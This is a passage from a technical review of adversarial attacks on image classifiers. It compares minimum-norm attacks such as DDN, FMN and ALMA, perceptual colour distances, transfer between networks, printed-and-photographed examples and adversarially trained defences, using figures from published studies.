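These results conflict with Carlini and Wagner's. In their paper, DeepFool's mean change on ImageNet was almost three times as large as their own attack's (0.91 against 0.32). Here the means are 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner. The two groups used different implementations and pictures. *AttackBench* later showed how much the implementation alone can matter, so I would not treat either ranking as settled.

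For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues reported means over the attacks that succeeded. The "hardest" columns show results for the worst of the nine possible targets for each picture, or the worst of 100 targets on ImageNet.

| Pictures and target | Carlini-Wagner | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| MNIST, hardest | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.53 |
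| CIFAR-10, average | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet, average | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 2.22 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

DDN reached every target except on ImageNet with 100 steps, where it missed 0.5% of the hardest targets. On the two small-image datasets, it came within 7% of the Carlini-Wagner attack in 100 steps. The ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence because its Carlini-Wagner figures come from the 2016 paper, not from a new run on the same images.

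### FMN: the same idea for other norms

DDN works only with the L2 norm. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Roli and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends it to L0, L1 and L-infinity, and can be targeted. As Scionis and colleagues describe, FMN stores the smallest successful perturbation so far, lowers the limit towards that perturbation's norm after a success, and raises the limit after a failure. These adjustments become smaller during the run, whereas DDN's stay at 5%.

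The way to bring a perturbation back within the limit depends on the norm. For L-infinity, the attack can cut every change larger than ε down to ε. For L1, it has to find an amount to subtract from the size of every change so that the sizes add up to the limit. Changes smaller than that amount become zero, so the L1 version tends to alter few channels.

### ALMA: adjusting the penalty during one run

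Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, went back to a sum of distance and penalty, but made the weight of the penalty adjust itself. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(d, ρ, μ)

Here D is any distance with a usable gradient, and d is negative only when the attack has reached its label. For a target t, d is the Carlini-Wagner margin divided by a difference between the network's highest logits, similar to the ratio in AutoAttack. μ has the same role as c.

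After every step, ALMA computes the slope of P with respect to d and moves μ towards it. The slope is larger than μ while the attack is failing and smaller once it succeeds. With μ = 1 and ρ = 1, for example, the slope is 2.125 if the attack is failing with d = 0.5, and 0.444 if it has succeeded with d = −0.5. In a run of 1,000 steps, the new μ is nine tenths of the old value plus a tenth of the slope, which gives 1.11 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. The penalty therefore gains weight relative to the distance until the label changes, and loses weight afterwards.

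The averaging prevents μ from jumping. On one MNIST digit, ALMA ended with an L2 norm of 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. The other number, ρ, makes the penalty steeper. Every ten steps, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has never succeeded and d has hardly improved.

Standard augmented Lagrangian methods solve a full minimisation before each change of μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks, so ALMA updates μ and the image together. They compared it with the earlier attacks, counting any wrong label as a success. For each data set, the table gives the geometric mean of the median L2 norms on three networks, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training.

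| Attack | Forward passes, ImageNet | Median L2, CIFAR-10 | Median L2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 67,479 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA, short run | 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Targeted APGD with a search over ε | 6,096 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The gap was larger than average on the undefended ImageNet network, where the median distance was 0.21 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.10 for both FMN and ALMA. So the distances Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 may be well above the true minimum. The smallest medians in the table come from APGD, a fixed-budget attack that Rony and colleagues reran at many values of ε. This took about six times as much computation as ALMA.

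On a defended MNIST network called CROWN-IBP, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 2.6% of the digits. ALMA succeeded on all of them in 1,000 steps, with a median perturbation size of 1.26. Although ALMA is the better attack on average, DDN found smaller perturbations on this network, with a median of 0.97 and a success rate of 99.3%.

### Replacing the L2 norm with a colour difference

All these attacks minimise a pixel norm, which does not measure how visible a change is to people. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) therefore replaced the L2 norm in the Carlini-Wagner sum with CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference, and called the attack PerC-C&W. A second version, PerC-AL, alternates between changing the label and reducing the colour difference.

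CIEDE2000 is a formula that makers of screens and printed materials use to check colours. It converts red, green and blue values into lightness and two colour axes, then weights the differences to match human vision. According to Rony and colleagues, people cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 on close inspection, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

Applying the formula to a mid-grey pixel shows how a larger L2 norm can go with a smaller visible difference.

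| Change, in levels out of 255 | L2 norm, in levels | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue up by 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| All three channels up by 8 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| Red and blue up by 8, green down by 8 | 13.9 | 11.4 |

Brightening all three channels keeps the pixel grey. The L2 norm of this change is 73% larger than that of the blue change, but the colour difference is a third smaller. The third change has the same L2 norm as the second and nearly four times the colour difference. An attack that minimises CIEDE2000 would therefore use the second change rather than the third, while one that minimises L2 would treat them as equal. FGSM makes changes like the third whenever the signs for a pixel's channels disagree.

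ALMA can minimise CIEDE2000 or LPIPS without other changes, because it only needs the gradient of the distance D. The next table compares it with attacks designed for these two distances and with Carlini-Wagner attacks that Rony and colleagues adapted. The LPA attack limits LPIPS. The figures are again geometric means of medians over three networks.

| Distance | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
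| CIEDE2000 | Adapted Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| CIEDE2000 | PerC-AL, 1,000 steps | 2.72 | 3.42 |
| CIEDE2000 | ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS | Adapted Carlini-Wagner | 0.0047 | 0.0207 |
| LPIPS | LPA with a search over its limit | 0.0539 | 0.0579 |
| LPIPS | ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.0060 | 0.0113 |

PerC-AL's result may not reflect the quality of its method, because Rony and colleagues checked its code against published test values for CIEDE2000 and found errors that produced wrong distances and gradients. The LPIPS result for ImageNet also depends on the network. ALMA's LPIPS was about a tenth of the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack's on the undefended network (0.0024 against 0.0239) but somewhat higher on both defended networks.

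The CIEDE2000 figures add up differences over a whole picture, so the visibility scale for a single colour does not apply to them directly. The comparison gives no L2 norms for these versions either, and nobody in it looked at the pictures. It shows that ALMA lowers each score well. Whether the pictures look better depends on the score, because an attack that minimises a score will use any change the score doesn't measure. CIEDE2000 compares pixels one by one and ignores texture, and Ghildyal and Liu's attacks showed that LPIPS has weaknesses too.

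### Sparse changes and smooth ones

The L1 norm sums the sizes of all changes, so an attack can reach the same total with a few large changes or many small ones. To study how attacks distribute their changes, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three untargeted L1 attacks, including FMN, with an added cap on the change to each channel.

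A cap of 32 levels or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate in all 18 undefended combinations of attack, network and data set. On an ImageNet network, one attack kept 95% with a cap of 4 levels. When capped and uncapped perturbations had the same L1 norm, capping reduced the median largest change from 117 levels to 4 and raised the effective number of altered channels from 215 to 1,770.

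In a separate test, the cap lowered the median LPIPS by 68% for this attack and by 38% for FMN. The capped pictures would probably also have scored better on L2. Shirian and colleagues define the effective number of channels as the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, so an eightfold increase in that number at the same L1 norm reduces the L2 norm to about a third.

The attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10, FMN fooled the network on 91.9% of pictures when it stayed within the cap during the search, but on only 3.8% when the researchers cut off the large changes afterwards. Some defended networks were also much more sensitive to the cap, and on two trained against L-infinity attacks, one attack could not keep 95% of its success under any cap.

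In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the exponent of the norm between 1 and 2. For each exponent, they chose the budget that cut a network's accuracy to a third of its normal value, then measured how sparse and smooth the perturbations were. Exponents from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness. The best exponents clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks and were usually higher for transformers.

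I am less convinced that an exponent of 1.3 to 1.5 is a good choice in general. As the exponent rose, smoothness mostly rose and sparsity mostly fell. Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure from 0 to 1, then looked for the exponent whose lowest score was highest. With two opposing trends, that procedure tends to pick a value in the middle. They also had to use a different attack at exactly 1, which explains part of the surprising result that sparsity peaked near 1.3. Their study involved no viewers, and in Sen and colleagues' viewer study an exponent of 3 fitted best.

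### Minimum-norm ensembles in 2026

The newest approach to measuring robustness combines several of these attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation any of them finds for each picture. Scionis and colleagues used the algorithm described earlier to divide up to 12,000 passes per picture among the attacks in their pool. For L2, the passes went to ALMA, another constrained-optimisation attack and a minimum-norm version of APGD, and none went to DDN. FMN received passes for the other three norms, up to 1,000 of the 12,000 for L-infinity.

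They built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others. The table shows the number of those 13 networks on which the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The first comparison covers the whole curve of accuracy against ε, and the second covers only the ε that AutoAttack's leaderboard normally uses.

| Norm | Whole curve | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|
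| L1 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 |

At the usual L2 limit, accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. At the usual L-infinity limit, accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack. Researchers have worked on this setting most, so there was probably little left to gain.

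Every attack in the pool needs gradients, so a defence that hides or distorts them can make the whole ensemble fail. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes one attack that works without gradients. Any wrong label counts as a success for the ensembles, so they do not replace the older targeted measurements.

### One fixed budget or the smallest change

The simplest argument for a fixed budget is that it makes the problem easier to solve. An attack can enforce a limit on the norm by scaling or clipping the perturbation after each step, but no equally simple operation can make the network output a particular label. The attack can also stop as soon as it fools the network. On the 13 test networks, AutoAttack under L2 needed between 372 passes per picture for a weak network and 7,006 for a strong one. If everyone uses the same ε, researchers can also compare a new defence with published results without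 repeating the earlier experiments.

An attack with a fixed budget measures a network's accuracy at only one perturbation limit. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues tested two defended MNIST networks with three minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest change that fooled the network for each digit. At an L2 limit of 1.5, their own network classified 87.2% of the digits correctly and an older defence 67.3%. At 2.0, the figures were 74.8% and 38.6%. They could make both comparisons from the sizes of the same changes, whereas AutoAttack would need a new run for each limit.

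In that case the same network was better at both limits, but the ranking can change with the limit. Scionis and colleagues found pairs of defences whose curves cross beyond the usual ε. All ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking as ε changed.

Minimum-norm curves can also save computation. More passes can only find smaller perturbations, so they can only lower a network's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an old defence's curve after all 12,000 at every ε, the tester can reject the new defence without running the remaining passes.

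If the attack is weak, the curve overstates the network's robustness. At the same limit of 1.5, DeepFool alone left an undefended MNIST network with an accuracy of 81.8%, while the three attacks together reduced it to 40.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found that FGSM exaggerated the benefit of retraining a network on attacked pictures and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. Fixed-budget tests have the same weakness.

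Minimum-norm testing still requires an arbitrary choice of norm, which can reverse a ranking. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks came first of 20 under that norm but in the bottom half under the other three. To rank defences without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each defence's curve by the area for an imaginary defence that resists attacks on each picture as well as the best real defence does on that picture. The area gives equal weight to every ε up to the point where even the imaginary defence fails. Some changes near the upper end may be noticeable to people or alter what the picture shows. A developer who cares only about invisible changes would look at the lower part of the curve, and would need a visibility limit to decide where that part ends.

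A minimum-norm attack is more useful to an attacker with one picture and one target because it shows how small the change can be. But the resulting image lies just across the decision boundary, so even a slight disturbance may restore the original label.

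## Why an attacker may accept a larger perturbation

In the four-pixel example, the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 ends in a three-way tie, and rounding to whole levels makes the image lose the label t. Carlini and Wagner could repair such cases because they knew in advance what rounding would do. An attacker often knows less about what will happen to an image. Software may compress or resize it, someone may print and photograph it, or a different network from the one the attacker used may label it.

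Resizing especially weakens fine-grained changes. Halving an image's width and height usually averages each block of four pixels. If an attack changes the four pixels by ε with random signs, their average typically changes by only ε/2, whereas an equal change to all four is fully preserved. JPEG compression also removes mostly fine detail.

A larger perturbation can keep the label at t despite such losses. With κ = 2, the four-pixel attack needs an L2 norm of 0.673 instead of 0.451, but t then leads both s and k by 2. A disturbance of 0.083 in every pixel, or 21 levels, can reduce the lead over s by at most 24 × 0.083 = 2, and the lead over k by less. The label therefore stays t if every pixel changes by less than that.

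### Transfer to another network

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made on. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, uses "surrogate" for the network the example was made on and "victim" for the network under attack.

The two networks have slightly different decision boundaries, so a picture just inside t's region on the surrogate may fall outside it on the victim. Suppose the victim gives the unaltered four-pixel picture the same logits as the surrogate, but its weights for t relative to s are 9 instead of 10 on pixels 1 and 2. The perturbation for κ = 0 then leaves t's logit on the victim 0.625 below those of both s and k. The example transfers for any κ above 0.71, and the perturbation's L2 norm at κ = 0.71 is 17% larger than at κ = 0.

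Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on MNIST, each on half of the training digits, and made adversarial examples on one of them with κ between 0 and 40. The share that transferred to the other network rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. Examples from an ordinary network also transferred to a defensively distilled one, but the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

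With a κ of 20, the surrogate gives the target a probability at least 485 million times that of any other digit. The absolute values of its ten logits must add up to at least 20, while the average sum in Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network was 5.8. They reported no norms for these examples, so we don't know how much more visible this κ made the perturbations.

Carlini and Wagner also recommended testing new defences this way. A developer makes high-confidence examples on an undefended network and checks that they fail on the defended one. The test works even if the defence hides gradients, because the attack uses only those of the undefended network.

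Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer on ImageNet with ε = 16 levels. They used four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a variant of Inception v3, and Inception v4. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 pictures on each network and tested them on the other three. The transfer rate is the share of examples successful on the surrogate that also cause an error on the victim. The error rates in the table cover all 1,000 pictures, including those a network misclassifies even without an attack (about 22% for Inception v3).

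| Attack | Errors on the surrogate | Transfer rate | Errors on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Iterated, untargeted | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that did best on the surrogate transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks may overfit by exploiting details of one network's weights that another network lacks. The iterated untargeted attack has a lower transfer rate than the other untargeted attack, but it causes almost as many errors on the victim because it fools the surrogate on more pictures and so has more examples that could transfer.

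All three transfer rates rose with ε. Between the two copies of Inception v3, doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of examples that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the victim by more than 20%. The larger perturbation therefore mainly helps an attacker who can't inspect the victim. It also makes the attack easier to notice. Viewers in Zhao and colleagues' study flagged 42% of altered pictures at ε = 16.

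*Latent Transfer Attack* plots transfer success against the share of pictures that viewers took for originals, and describes a trade-off between attack strength and image quality. Viewers mistook 57% of the pictures from the least visible of its four attacks for originals, a far higher share than for the other three.

### Why a chosen label transfers less often

Kurakin and colleagues' transfer rates count any error on the victim, even for the attack that targets the least likely class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the target label. In the four-pixel example with κ = 0, the victim scores s and k equally and t below both. A slight change towards k would cause an error, but not the one the attacker wanted. A targeted attack depends on where the victim's region for t lies.

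Targeted transfer can be rare when the two networks have different designs. *AIM* (2025) reports targeted attacks on a vision transformer, whose design is very different from that of convolutional networks such as Inception. The best earlier method, which used a convolutional surrogate, produced the chosen label in 5.90% of cases on average over three target classes, compared with 24.39% for the paper's own method.

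The success rate also depends on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as its surrogate and attacked seven networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average success rate was 93.6% when the target was "bicycle" but 40.5% when it was "road". For "road", the rate ranged from 14.6% on one network to 93.1% on a vision transformer. The paper's explanation is that networks recognise some classes by colours or other coarse features that an adversarial example can't easily imitate.

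A better search can also improve transfer. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), an attack that minimised cross-entropy for a random target transferred from one convolutional network to another 11.3% of the time. Adding a fine-tuning stage raised this to 50.3%.

### Printed and photographed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3. They deliberately did not control the phone's angle or distance precisely.

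The destruction rate measures how much printing and photographing the pictures damages the attack. It is the share of pictures classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. If an attack fools the network on 48 pictures and photographing restores the correct label on 6 of them, the rate is 12.5%.

Each test used 102 random pictures and then 102 selected ones. A picture could be selected only if, before printing, the attack made the classifier assign the wrong label a probability of at least 80%. The table shows the destruction rates, with ε in levels.

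| Attack | Pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, untargeted | Selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterated, untargeted | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, untargeted | Selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterated, least likely class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
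| Iterated, least likely class | Selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

FGSM's coarse noise survived printing and photographing best, and raising ε from 2 to 16 cut its destruction rate on random pictures to about a fifth. At ε = 16 the PSNR is only 24 dB, so the more reliable attack leaves visible grain. The attack on the least likely class nearly always fooled the network before printing, but photographing removed most of its effect. At ε = 4, the network correctly classified 75.8% of the photographed adversarial examples, compared with 76.8% of the photographed originals.

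These figures again count any wrong label, so they do not measure how often a chosen one survives. At ε = 16, at most 27.8% of the successful least-likely examples kept their target label, and the true share may be much lower. FGSM was untargeted here, so part of its advantage may come from an easier task.

The selected pictures did worse under the iterated attacks, which is surprising because a more confident error should be harder to undo. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that these attacks often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which a camera destroys. This is consistent with the results for κ, because Carlini and Wagner's attack could enlarge the perturbation to gain confidence, while here ε was fixed. The 80% threshold is also low by comparison, since it guarantees a lead of only 1.4 in logits.

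Kurakin and colleagues then applied simpler changes to 1,000 digital pictures at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the untargeted examples and less than 20% of the least-likely ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterated attacks, but none undid every example.

Small changes can survive printing if the attack accounts for the printer and camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with six ImageNet pictures and a different network, using untargeted attacks. In one version of the iterated attack, they printed and photographed the pictures at every step and measured the loss on the photographs. The table shows how many of the six photographed pictures the network classified correctly. Without an attack, the network classified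 five correctly.

| ε in levels | Ordinary iterated attack | Attack that includes printing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 |

The second attack was more effective at 4 levels than the ordinary one was at 16. Its main drawback was the extra work, since the whole experiment took 113 printouts. The results were also specific to the printing process. When the network received the digital files directly, it still classified three of the six correctly at ε = 4. Six pictures are too few for a reliable success rate, and the experiment provides no evidence about chosen labels.

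Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where they placed an altered picture in the scene to disrupt a network that detects vehicles and pedestrians. The network's detection score was 43.3% with the unaltered picture. An attack that ignored how the simulator would render the picture lowered the score to 38.7%, with no limit on its changes. An attack that accounted for the rendering lowered it to 33.2%, with changes limited to 2 levels. A large perturbation can thus partly make up for not knowing what will happen to the picture, but it doesn't always do this well.

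### Networks trained to resist attacks

An attacker may also need a larger perturbation because the network is harder to fool. Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks, which gave little protection against iterated attacks. Developers have since had more success by training on iterated attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, tests them with untargeted attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet networks, the newest from 2024. At ε = 4 levels, AutoAttack reduced their average accuracy to 46.69%. The most robust network kept 62.12%, compared with 78.80% on unaltered pictures, so the attack failed on about 79% of the pictures it normally gets right. A targeted attack at the same ε would also have failed on those pictures, unless AutoAttack missed a perturbation that worked. An ordinary Inception v3 kept an accuracy of 5.5%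 under Kurakin and colleagues' iterated attack at that ε.

The defence also made the 30 networks less accurate on unaltered pictures, by an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

Rony and colleagues' results for ALMA imply a typical median L2 norm of about 0.65 on the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, six to seven times the 0.10 on the undefended one. A norm of 0.65 spread over a whole photograph is still less than half a level per channel. Adversarial training can therefore multiply the norm needed for an arbitrary error without making the change visible, though a chosen label would usually require a larger norm.

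When the perturbation becomes visible, it may look less like noise. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied this in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, using models of the human visual system. Each model predicts how strongly a brain region responds to a picture by applying a linear formula, fitted to brain scans, to the output of an inner layer of an image network. The researchers chose regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes, and altered pictures to raise or lower the predicted response.

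McNeal and Ratan Murty could drastically shift the predictions of standard models with a small fixed L2 budget, but the perturbations rarely transferred from one standard model to another. Models built on adversarially trained networks predicted brain responses about as well and were much more stable. The researchers then increased the budget for each model until the attack had the same effect on all of them. Attacks on the adversarially trained models required substantially larger perturbations, and these transferred better, especially to other adversarially trained models. Random noise of the same size had less effect, so size alone does not explain the transfer.

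The larger changes also had recognisable content. Attacks on the face region's predicted response made pictures look either more or less like faces. Attacks on the scene region raised its predicted response by turning people into parts of the background, and lowered it by blurring or erasing parts of the scene. Perturbations from standard models left the pictures looking unchanged.

An attacker may accept a larger perturbation because a smaller one would not fool the classifier. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, for example, ignored noise, so only a visible change could fool it. Adversarial training probably has a similar effect by teaching a network to ignore patterns that a small perturbation can fake, so that an attacker has to alter larger features that people also use. But McNeal and Ratan Murty targeted predicted brain responses, not class labels, and they did not test the altered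 pictures on people's brains.

A meaningful change makes an attack more reliable but may give it away. If a dog begins to look like an airplane, a person may notice, and eventually "airplane" is no longer an error. But a robust network's categories can still be quite different from a person's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet networks, which kept between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 levels. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the networks would confidently give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

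Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks could match each person's choice. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous.

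Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. The networks' labels matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not match people's labels noticeably more often. The pictures came from a generator, not from altered photographs, so the study did not measure what a targeted attack on a photograph would look like. It shows that a robust network can confidently give a label that most people would reject, even when the picture contains recognisable shapes.
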